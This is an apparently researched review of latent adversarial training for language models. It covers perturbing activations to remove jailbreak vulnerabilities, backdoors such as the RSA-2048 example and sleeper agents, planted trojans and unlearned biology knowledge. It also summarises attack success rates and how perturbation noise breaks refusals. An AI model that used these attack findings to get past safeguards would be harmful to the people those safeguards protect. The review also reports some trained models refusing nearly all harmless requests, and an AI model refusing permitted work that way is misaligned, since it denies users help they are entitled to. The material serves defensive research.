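*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) suggested a more direct method. While the model being trained, called the Agent, processes an input, an adversary called the Surgeon looks for a change to the Agent's activations that makes its output much worse. Training then teaches the Agent to behave well despite the change. The Surgeon doesn't need to factor anything to expose the RSA-2048 model. Some of the model's activations must record whether the primes have appeared, and the Surgeon only has to find and change them.

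The Surgeon needs limits, because with complete freedom it would always win. If the aim is for a model never to write a certain word, the Surgeon could raise that word's score in the last layer, which would reveal nothing about the model. Jermyn suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. The method would also fail against a model whose internal workings were too well disguised, so Jermyn thought the method had to be used from early in training, before a model could learn to deceive robustly.

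### When behaviour changes in a jump

Readers of Jermyn's proposal objected that bad behaviour may not vary continuously with the activations. One of them gave the example of the RSA-2048 model, in which a single activation might be close to zero for ordinary inputs and very large when the input contains the two primes. A Surgeon limited to small changes can't make this activation large directly. It would have to make many small changes in earlier layers that add up to a large one, which might be as hard as finding the primes.

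For example, suppose the switch s is 0 normally and 10 when the primes are present, and harm is max(0, s − 5). If the Surgeon may change each activation by at most 1, and changes to earlier layers don't affect the switch, the model is consistently harmless throughout the latent ball, so LAT has nothing to correct. Allowing a change of 6 would bring harmful states into the ball, but a gradient search starting from s = 0 would still have no slope to follow, because harm stays at zero until s passes 5.

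The reader suggested limiting the Surgeon's total change instead of capping the change to each activation. With 1,000 activations, a cap of 1 on each allows a total change of 1,000. If the Surgeon could divide that total freely, it could move one switch by 10 and have most of it left. Jermyn accepted the point and proposed basing the cap on how large the model's weights could make an activation. With N neurons per layer and weights and inputs of about 1, an activation after d layers could reach about N^d, or a billion for three layers of 1,000 neurons. A cap that high would let the Surgeon flip the switch, but it would also allow the arbitrary damage that Jermyn wanted to prevent.

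Another reader asked whether training against the Surgeon might simply teach the model to hide its switches better. Jermyn agreed that it might, but hoped that becoming truly robust would be easier for a model than hiding them. The two objections show that consistency in a latent ball is evidence about a hidden behaviour only if the ball contains the states that cause it and the search can find them, though neither shows that the method fails on real networks.

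### A theory for perturbed embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs a language model's token embeddings to make it more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get it to write text it was trained to refuse. Attackers can change only the tokens, so it isn't obvious why perturbing the embeddings should help. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, April 2026) offers an explanation based on a model simple enough to solve with algebra.

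In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Here each prompt contains N examples and a question x_q. Each example is a list x of d₀ normally distributed numbers with the answer y = w·x. The vector w is different in every prompt, and the model has to infer it from the examples to answer the question. The model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual non-linear step. An embedding matrix W first turns each x into a list of d numbers.

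During training, an adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. During testing, the attacker instead changes the original numbers in the last M examples, each by up to ρ, which imitates a jailbreak that adds text to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

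The σs are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches the input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, training with a larger ε lowers the bound on the error under an attack on the inputs.

With two singular values of 1, the middle fraction is 2 when ε is 0, 1 when ε is 1 and about 0.12 when ε is 2. With singular values of 2 and 0.5, it is still about 15 when ε is 1. The bound therefore favours an embedding matrix that stretches all directions by similar amounts.

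The solution also shows where the protection comes from. If the inputs are single numbers with a variance of 1 and there are many examples, the trained model's answer is approximately

ŵ · x_q · σ² / (σ² + ε²),

where ŵ is its estimate of w from the examples. With σ = 1, the last factor is 1 when ε is 0, 0.5 when ε is 1 and 0.1 when ε is 3. An attack that changes ŵ therefore has less effect on the answer, but only because the model relies less on the examples. As ε grows, the answer approaches zero for every question, which makes the model perfectly consistent and useless. The bound allows for this, because the constant covers the error of a model that always answers zero.

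The bound doesn't determine how large the singular values will be after training. If σ and ε both double, the fraction stays the same, so a model could cancel the benefit of a larger ε by enlarging its embeddings. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling their embeddings.

The theorem simplifies real language models in other ways too. Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on the true training loss, from a specially chosen starting point. Their adversary never perturbs the question. The proof also requires d ≤ d₀. This fits language models if d₀ is the vocabulary size, which is usually much larger than the embedding dimension. But tokens are discrete symbols, whereas the theorem's inputs are normally distributed numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a related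 classification problem, also with linear transformers.

Fu and Wang tested the role of the singular values by adding a penalty on their variance to CAT and training six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The results were mixed. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate of one attack that appends tokens to a request fell from 23.6% to 15.6%, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna-7B, the attack's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, while the win rate on ordinary requests rose from 36.7% to 65.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, that win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

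The new method also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in standard CAT, which could explain some of the gains in answer quality. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 on two of the models produced no consistent trend in robustness or quality. Fu and Wang suspect that their optimiser, which rescales gradients, cancelled much of the effect. They kept ε at 0.05 in every experiment, so they did not test the theory's main prediction, that larger perturbations of the embeddings give more protection against attacks on the tokens.

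## How is latent adversarial training done in language models, and what has it achieved?

Developers usually make a chat model safe by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This training rewards refusals only when the model's hidden activations have their normal values. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when those values change.

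Researchers gave 100 harmful requests to each of 12 open models and added random noise to the activations of one layer at a time. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful. Without noise, the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B very rarely gave harmful answers. With noise in the most fragile layer, they answered 41% and 45% of the requests harmfully, respectively. For 96% and 89% of the requests, noise in at least one layer led to a harmful answer. When the noise was replaced with perturbations chosen using a gradient, the rates for the most fragile layer rose to 82% and 74%.

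Gu and colleagues describe these changes as small, but they scaled the noise to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activations, which makes the perturbation as long as the activation vector it is added to. But random noise is as inefficient here as it is on images. With 4,096 activations per token, a perturbation aimed directly at a fairly flat boundary between refusing and complying could be about 64 times shorter and have the same effect. The experiment is good evidence that refusals are fragile, but it doesn't measure how close that boundary is.

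From eight of the models, the researchers collected 4,862 cases in which noise turned a safe answer into a harmful one. They used 60% of these cases for training and the rest for testing. Their training method adds random noise to the fragile layers and teaches the model to give its original safe answer anyway. After 20 steps, they blend the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of general ability. The attack success rates below are averages over the most fragile layer and its neighbours:

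| Chat model | Attack success before | Attack success after | School maths before | School maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57% | 22% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 9% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 28% | 82% | 79% |

Despite its name, layer-wise adversarial patch training never searches for the worst perturbation. The most fragile layer also changed in all three models, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen, so training may have moved part of the weakness instead of removing it.

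### Perturbing the embeddings

Adversarial training for language models first used real text. R2D2 (2024) searches for token sequences that draw out harmful answers and trains the model to refuse them. One search can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) proposed CAT, which instead uses a gradient search over token embeddings.

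Each training example contains a harmful request x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. Let p(y | x, δ) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to the request x when the perturbation δ is in place. The inner search looks for

max over δ of log p(ŷ | x, δ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i.

This is a targeted search, because it tries to make one particular bad answer likely. The usual search on images is untargeted and only tries to make the right answer unlikely. The weight update then lowers

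−log p(y | x, δ) + log p(ŷ | x, δ) − log p(y′ | x′),

where y′ is a good answer to an ordinary request x′, with no perturbation. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves normal behaviour, since a model could satisfy the first two by refusing everything. In the version that Fu and Wang analyse, a weight on the first two terms sets how much safety counts against ordinary helpfulness.

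The second term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it long after the harmful answer has become very unlikely. Lowering that answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces log p(ŷ) by 4.6. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs to keep training from pushing the terms too far. R2D2 instead uses −log(1 − p(ŷ)), which falls by only 0.01 over the same range and so levels off without a cut-off. But when Xhonneux and colleagues tried that loss in CAT, they could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful.

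They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a model's token embeddings and ran ten search steps per example. The safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that." For efficiency, they trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model.

A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It measures how much more strongly the perturbed model prefers the safe answer to the harmful one than the original model did without a perturbation:

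m = log [p(y | x, δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x, δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)].

Here p₀ denotes the original model's probabilities. The loss is (m − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant chosen in advance. If β is 0.25, the loss is lowest at m = 2, when the odds in favour of the safe answer are about 7.4 times what they were originally. A larger m raises the loss, which discourages drift towards refusing everything.

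Training with either CAT or CAPO made five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters much more resistant to jailbreaks written in ordinary tokens. In the best case, none of the tested attacks succeeded. Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2. The R2D2 model often refused harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in its training data, while models trained with CAT or CAPO refused such requests much less often. However, the jailbreak tests used only 40 harmful behaviours, so an attack that failed on all of them could still plausibly have a true success rate as high as 7%.

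### Perturbing deeper layers without a target

Casper and colleagues perturbed hidden layers to guard against unknown failures, so their search for perturbations had to be untargeted. They planted eight trojans in each model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial ones at the input (the token embeddings, for language models), adversarial ones at a hidden layer, or random ones of the same norm at that hidden layer.

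| Task | Model | Hidden layer perturbed | Planted trojans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | The output of the last residual block | Four added patches and four natural features, each leading to a wrong label |
| Spotting text that describes injuries | DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | Eight mislabelled sentences |
| Generating text | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 of 32 | Eight keywords, each followed by a nonsense sentence |

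They ran each method with several radii and tested the model at many points during training. For each method, they drew a curve through the best combinations of clean and robust performance, and compared the areas under the curves. On photographs, LAT enlarged this area by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack not used in training and for the patch trojans. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. On the injury task, LAT's advantage was 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for trojans.

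Comparing LAT with random perturbations tests whether searching for perturbations matters. LAT gave better trade-offs than random noise in most of the tests, as expected from the geometry of random directions. On the injury task, LAT did best mainly where clean and robust performance were evenly balanced, and the other two methods sometimes did better elsewhere.

At most points in most runs, adversarial training on pixels left the image classifier less robust to the 18 unfamiliar attacks than it was before training. Robustness did improve in some runs, so this does not contradict the gains that Kaufmann and colleagues found with similar training and the same attacks.

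Text generation gave mixed results. Casper and colleagues repeated the experiment with two datasets of good and bad answers, planting the same eight trojans each time. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding-space training with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, but worse with BeaverTails, although there it was better at making the model forget harmful text. Since the trojans were the same, the data used for the clean fine-tuning must have affected which method removed them better.

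In some runs, the model became more likely to produce a trojan's planted nonsense after its trigger keyword. This happened with all three kinds of perturbation, at certain settings and stopping times. The clean training examples contained no triggers, so the training never directly penalised the planted behaviour.

The comparison is also somewhat biased towards LAT, because Casper and colleagues tried several hidden layers and chose one with good clean and robust performance, whereas training at the input has no layer to choose. This alone is unlikely to explain the large gains on photographs, but it could explain an advantage of about 1%.

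### Pushing towards a specific bad answer

When developers know roughly which behaviour they want to remove, they can give the latent search a target. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did this with pairs of safe and harmful answers. Their search minimises

−log p(ŷ | x, δ) − log(1 − p(y | x, δ)),

which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The weight update then swaps the two answers and minimises

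−log p(y | x, δ) − log(1 − p(ŷ | x, δ)) + a loss on ordinary requests.

They perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and chose the limit by trial and error. They changed the activations only at the prompt's tokens. The search for a perturbation uses the harmful answer and the weight update uses the refusal, so a perturbation fitted to the harmful answer's tokens would not correspond to particular tokens in the refusal.

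Sheshadri and colleagues tried two versions of the loss on ordinary requests. One trains the model to reproduce the answers in a dataset of normal conversations. The other penalises the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's on those conversations. The KL penalty generally preserved abilities better. They suggest that copying answers may harm a model that is already better than the dataset.

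They started with refusal training, which uses the same safe and harmful answers without perturbations, and then added perturbations of both the embeddings and the deeper layers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with attack success rates in the first six rows:

| Test | Original chat model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
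| Automated rewriting | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search, first method | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Token search, second method | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompt with token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training on its own made the model more vulnerable to automated rewriting, and adding perturbations more than reversed this. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 2.6 points. It still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones.

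These success rates depend heavily on which judge scores the answers. A different automatic judge put the success rate of rewriting attacks on the original model at 54.0% instead of 8.9%, though it ranked the training methods similarly. When the researchers checked answers by hand, they found that in some cases most of those their main judge had marked as harmful might not have been harmful. They could also still get past the trained model with their own prompts, and later attackers have also done so.

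The Llama-3 results don't separate the effect of the deeper perturbations from that of the embedding perturbations. On Llama-2-7B, the researchers also tested embedding perturbations alone, which cut the success rate of automated rewriting attacks from 17.7% to 3.0% and of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3%. Adding perturbations in deeper layers gave the best average robustness of all the methods, but success rates were already low, leaving little room for improvement. The combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network and about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2.

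On Llama-3-8B, removing the target harmful answer from the search gave similar or slightly worse protection against most attacks and did less damage to general abilities. Protection was much worse against prefilling and one of the token-search attacks.

### Trojans and unwanted knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove trojans from five language models that other researchers had prepared for a competition. Each model gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a secret trigger. Sheshadri's team assumed that a defender knows the kind of behaviour to look for but not the trigger, and trained the models on a general dataset of harmful and harmless answers.

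Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In one trojaned model, the average score with the trigger present was −12.9. DPO raised it to −8.7, and DPO with targeted LAT raised it to 2.7. In another, DPO raised the score from −4.6 to −4.3, and DPO with LAT raised it to 0.0. Without the trigger, trained models mostly scored between 3 and 4.5. DPO with LAT weakened all five trojans, including one that DPO alone made stronger.

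LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one point compared with DPO, but it lowered them by more than two points in one of the runs where the researchers also trained on other people's guesses at the triggers.

These results look much better than those of Casper and colleagues, where training sometimes strengthened the trojans. A likely reason is that the search had a useful target. The competition trojans all led to harmful answers, so perturbations that produce harmful answers may well activate the same parts of the network as the trigger. Casper and colleagues' untargeted search had nothing to direct it towards a particular nonsense sentence about pineapples or grapefruit.

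This limits what we can conclude from the trojan results about hidden misbehaviour in general. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, named after a 2024 experiment in which adversarial training failed to remove a backdoor triggered by signs that the year was 2024. Their evidence supports this claim when developers can describe the bad behaviour and have examples of something close to it, but it is much weaker for behaviour that nobody has thought of.

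The third use was unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model. LAT finds perturbations that help the model recall the unwanted text, and trains the model to fail to recall it even when they are applied. When its prompt contained a summary of the plot, Llama-2-7B scored 0.575 on a measure of familiarity with the Harry Potter books before unlearning, 0.116 after ordinary unlearning, and 0.039 after unlearning with LAT. MMLU fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

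A harder test used multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology, on which guessing gives 25%. The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 62.5%. An unlearning method based on gradient ascent lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to guessing. The researchers then retrained both unlearned models for up to 20 steps on the same two examples of the forgotten material. The score rose to 63.0% for the model trained without LAT and to 55.4% for the one trained with it.

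A model can appear to have lost some knowledge almost completely and still recover most of it from two examples. Across two unlearning methods and two subjects, retraining closed an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model when unlearning was done without LAT, and 59.9% when it was done with LAT. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it evidently remained. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not confirm their hypothesis that LAT removes the parts of a network responsible for bad behaviour.

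### Choosing a layer and a radius

Researchers choose the layer and radius mostly by testing, because nobody can look at a perturbed activation and judge whether the radius is too large, as a person can with a perturbed image. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and harder to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues report the same difficulty, and that their training became unstable unless they mixed in ordinary examples.

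Studies agree best about the last layers, which are a poor place to perturb. They differ about the rest:

- For the injury classifier, Casper and colleagues got the best results from layer 3 of 24. They scaled the radius to the size of each layer's activations to make the comparison fair.
- Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, perturbed one layer of Qwen3-8B at a time and found layers 8 to 16 the most effective. Perturbing only the embeddings was much less effective.
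- Sheshadri and colleagues usually did better with four evenly spaced layers than with one. But for one unlearning method, which works by scrambling the activations at a chosen layer, the best place was the layer just before it.

The radius can be too large as well as too small. When Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed an earlier layer with that same unlearning method, they had to shrink the radius because larger perturbations stopped the model from unlearning at all. They also replaced the round ball with one stretched along the directions in which activations vary most. In a test that also used low-rank adapters, unlearning became weaker but did less damage to general abilities.

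The radius that limits the perturbation differs between papers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an ℓ2 radius of 6 at the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models leaking private information, uses a radius of 2 at four layers between about 20% and 90% of the way through the network. These radii can't be compared directly because the size of activations varies between models and layers.

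The radius may not even be what limits the search. The first of those two studies takes 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If each step changes each activation by at most 0.001, as a signed gradient step would, 16 steps change it by at most 0.016. For a token with 4,096 activations, the greatest possible ℓ2 distance is then

0.016 × √4,096 ≈ 1.02,

well short of 6. With eight steps, as in the second study, it is about 0.51. In such a case, a larger radius would change nothing, and the number and size of the steps would determine the real neighbourhood. Merzouk and colleagues found that increasing the radius beyond 1 brought clearly diminishing returns. They take this as a sign that the method is not sensitive to the exact radius, but a search that stops early would produce the same pattern.

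### Using less computation

LAT takes much less computation than searching for adversarial text, but the inner search still accounts for most of what it uses. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight search steps take about two thirds of the computation. For language models used as classifiers, they reduced the computation needed for both the search and the rest of training.

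For the weight update, they freeze the model and train a small correction to the activations h at one layer:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The formula replaces the part of h along the few directions given by the matrix R with a learned value, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The search for a perturbation uses a copy of the model without the quarter of its neurons that matter least to the loss. The perturbation is then applied to the full model.

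On average, this reduced computation per training step by 29.6% and trained only 0.0118% as many weights as the whole model contains. It also gave up some robustness. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on classifying film reviews, under a token search that adds text to the end of each review:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Computation per step (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
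| No defence | 98% | 97% | – |
| R2D2 | 100% | 58% | 3,750 |
| LAT | 95% | 2% | 167 |
| CAT | 98% | 8% | 185 |
| Low-rank correction and smaller copy | 98% | 15% | 140 |

On a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, the low-compute method was more vulnerable to random added tokens (38% attack success) than to the token search (26%). With full LAT, random tokens succeeded 6% of the time. A gradient search had therefore missed some damaging inputs that random sampling could find.

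The correction also had to cover enough of the prompt. When it was applied only to the last token in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the token search succeeded 61% of the time. Extending it to the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%. He and colleagues prove that correcting the last token alone is not generally enough, because attention can carry information from earlier perturbed tokens into the answer.

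The protection from training depended heavily on how well the smaller copy searched for perturbations. When the complete model did the search, attacks succeeded 26% of the time after training. The rate was 33% with the least important quarter of the neurons removed, and 89% with half removed. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, so training on badly chosen perturbations gave almost no protection.

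### Training on personality statements

Targeted LAT also needs a lot of data, usually 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and 150,000 to 200,000 ordinary ones, according to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026). That paper and Merzouk and colleagues both replace these examples with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mentions a harmful request.

In the main version, every statement describes an undesirable trait, such as "I insult people." The latent search pushes the model towards agreeing, and training teaches it to answer "I do not agree with this statement." The method has no separate loss to preserve normal behaviour, and Merzouk and colleagues stop after 30 steps, when general abilities begin to decline. By then, the success rates of direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak on Qwen3-8B are close to zero.

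The method also worked on Mistral-7B, which started with much weaker safety training. Eight steps reduced attack success by 82% on average, but the reduction varied by attack. Success rates for the two token searches fell from 78% and 74% to 3% and 1%, while the rate for direct requests fell from 79% to 33% and the rate for one kind of automated rewriting fell from 73% to 25%. Most general abilities were unchanged, but accuracy on a word-prediction test fell from 68% to 59%.

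Because the correct response to all 66 statements is the same, a model could satisfy the training by disagreeing with everything. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, such as questions about medicine or computer security. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the model trained on personality statements refused 66%, and a model trained with standard targeted LAT refused 99%.

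That last figure contrasts sharply with the 99.8% of harmless requests that Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3 model answered. The two studies used different models, requests and ways of counting refusals, so LAT may not always have this effect. But the effect is to be expected if a latent ball around a harmful request also contains harmless requests on the same subject, because training the model to behave consistently throughout the ball would teach it to refuse them all.

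The choice of statements mattered less for safety than the theory behind the method suggests. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on irrelevant statements, on randomly shuffled answers, and on reversed answers that taught the model to claim bad traits and deny good ones. All three alternatives also eventually reached low attack success rates, but they severely damaged the models' general abilities. At an attack success rate of 5%, the main version scored at least 19% higher on a short version of MMLU than any alternative. Training a model to resist latent perturbations can therefore make it refuse more attacks even when the answers it is trained on are wrong. The content of the statements seems to matter mainly for keeping the model useful.

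## Does consistency in latent space predict robustness to real inputs?

An attacker who can only type prompts can't reach most of the points in a latent ball. Training and testing on those points helps against such an attacker only if models that resist latent perturbations also resist real prompts, including kinds that nobody has tried yet. In a 2024 talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Stephen Casper compared this approach to construction, where engineers may design a building to carry five times the heaviest load they expect. Perturbing a model's activations or weights similarly overloads the model by giving an attacker more power than an ordinary user has. The comparison isn't exact, because a heavier load presses on the same beams as an ordinary one, while a latent perturbation may push a model in directions that no prompt can.

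### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, looked for a link between resistance to latent-space attacks and resistance to input attacks. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B's knowledge of potentially dangerous biology, and saved eight versions of the model from each method's training run. They also included a version released by other researchers, for a total of 65.

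Five of Che and colleagues' eleven attacks changed only the prompt, through token searches, automated rewriting or handwritten text. The other six tampered with the model. One perturbed the token embeddings and another the activations at layer 5, each within an ℓ2 limit. One deleted the least important weights, and three briefly fine-tuned the model. Each attack had to work on any question, so that it couldn't succeed just by forcing particular answers. They measured success as the rise in accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, on which the original model scores 70% and guessing gives 25%.

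The results cover 65 models and 11 attacks. Three principal components, which are patterns of success across the attacks, explained 89% of the variation. This would be unlikely if each attack exploited a separate weakness. The embedding and layer-5 perturbations also tended to succeed on the same models as the best prompt attack, although none of the prompt attacks had been used in training the unlearned models.

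Some of this agreement may arise simply because versions from one training run differ in how far the unlearning had progressed, which could raise or lower the success of every attack together. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the 65 versions aren't independent, and they don't interpret their p-values formally.

Prompt attacks were also better than latent attacks at predicting other prompt attacks. Correlations between pairs of prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations with everything else. A tester who already has several prompt attacks may therefore learn little from adding a latent attack.

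The researchers tested whether the results of tampering attacks help predict the highest success of any prompt attack. They fitted a linear formula and checked it on unlearning methods left out of the fit. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 using only prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack's success.

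### Fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate

An overload test should be harder to pass than anything the model will meet in use. By that standard, fine-tuning was the most useful attack. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The table shows accuracy on the biology test for the best version from some of the methods:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
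|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Scrambled activations | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Scrambled activations with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Training against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Circuit breakers train a model so that its activations on harmful topics point in directions unrelated to the original ones. Prompt attacks recovered only 2 percentage points of accuracy from this version, but tampering recovered 40. The method in the last row resisted tampering best, but it cut the model's score on a conversation test from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

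Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) to the method that scrambles activations didn't help. Accuracy on the unlearned knowledge was higher than without LAT both before and after the attacks, and the attacks raised it about as much. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT made unlearned knowledge harder to recover, but they used a different base model. So a latent attack can be a useful test even where latent training doesn't help.

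The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed a private attack that most of the team could not see. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text still predicted this attack's success, but the other correlations were weaker. The better fine-tuning attack matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 versions. Latent attacks were also poor predictors of performance on the institute's own biology test, so a link found on one task may not hold on another.

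Che and colleagues then repeated the study with nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of the five prompt attacks, although the success of tampering did correlate with that of a private attack that works over several turns of conversation. Nine models are too few to settle the matter. Every model in both studies came from Llama-3-8B, so the results may not hold for other model families.

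### A simpler predictor

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) covered more model families, testing 33 open models on 300 harmful requests. It combined six prompt attacks that together used 727 prompts per request on each model, or more than seven million in all. A request counted as broken if any of its prompts succeeded. The six attacks took about 29 minutes of computing per request, compared with about five seconds for a gradient attack on the embeddings.

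Models vulnerable to the embedding attack also tended to be vulnerable to the prompt attacks. But the success of direct harmful requests, with no attack, was a better predictor of that vulnerability. Across families, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the success of the six combined attacks, while neither the embedding attack nor prefilling exceeded 0.90. Much of the link between latent and real attacks may therefore reflect how thoroughly developers had trained each model to refuse, rather than a special connection between the two kinds of perturbation.

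The embedding attack did give a better estimate of the combined success rate, and it ranked models better when Beyer and colleagues used fewer than 50 requests. Robust models seldom comply with direct requests, so a small sample often contains no failures. If a model complies with 2% of direct requests, a sample of 20 has a 67% chance of containing no failures, while a sample of 300 has a chance of about 0.2%.

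### Latent robustness depends on how hard the attacker searches

A weak search for attacks can make a model look consistent in latent space, just as it can make an image classifier look robust. The developers of circuit breakers reported that embedding attacks succeeded 15.7% and 9.6% of the time on two models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reached 100% on both after improving the search and checking several answers per attack. The paper describes embedding attacks as unrealistically strong for models whose weights are private, but recommends them as a check on claims of robustness.

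Current defences may not make any model strictly consistent around its prompts. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against every defence it compared. The successful attacks hardly changed the length or direction of the embeddings, so perturbation size was little use for grading attackers. The paper instead limits how many numbers in each embedding the attacker may change. For Gemma 2 9B, one setting allows changes to 112 of the 3,584 numbers.

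Latent robustness is therefore a matter of degree. A score measures how well a model withstands an attacker under particular restrictions, so scores from studies that restrict the attacker differently aren't comparable.

### Local error and coverage error

An accurate measurement near known prompts may still miss weaknesses elsewhere. Models that refuse a heavily optimised attack sometimes comply when someone merely rewords or translates the request. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way adversarial training approximates its objective. Ideally, training would minimise the average worst-case loss over all real prompts. But the search may miss the worst perturbation of a prompt, which causes a local error. Developers also have only a limited set of training prompts, which causes a coverage error if attackers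 use prompts unlike those in the set. CAT and LAT reduce the local error, but their list of harmful requests still limits their coverage.

Image classifiers have a similar problem, and generated images helped to reduce it. The problem is harder with language models because the attacker chooses which region of language to draw prompts from. Hu and colleagues therefore generate more prompts using a diffusion language model, which learns how prompts and answers occur together and can produce many plausible prompts for a given answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective. Distributional adversarial training (DAT) then applies CAT to these 1,600 prompts.

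They also prove a bound on the coverage error. Suppose the loss never exceeds M in size. Let τ be the average total variation distance between the generated prompts and the real ones, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. The average worst-case loss over generated prompts then differs from the average over real prompts by at most

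2Mτ.

With M = 5 and τ = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. The bound explains why realistic prompts should help, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of robustness, because nobody can measure τ for all the prompts that might lead to a harmful answer.

### Why perturbations and new prompts are both needed

Hu and colleagues compared DAT with several other defences on Llama-3-8B. One of them, MixAT, trains on both adversarial text and perturbed embeddings. Another trains on the generated prompts without perturbing them. The attack columns give the share of 100 harmful behaviours on which each attack succeeded, and the last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered:

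| Training | Token search | Random edits | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
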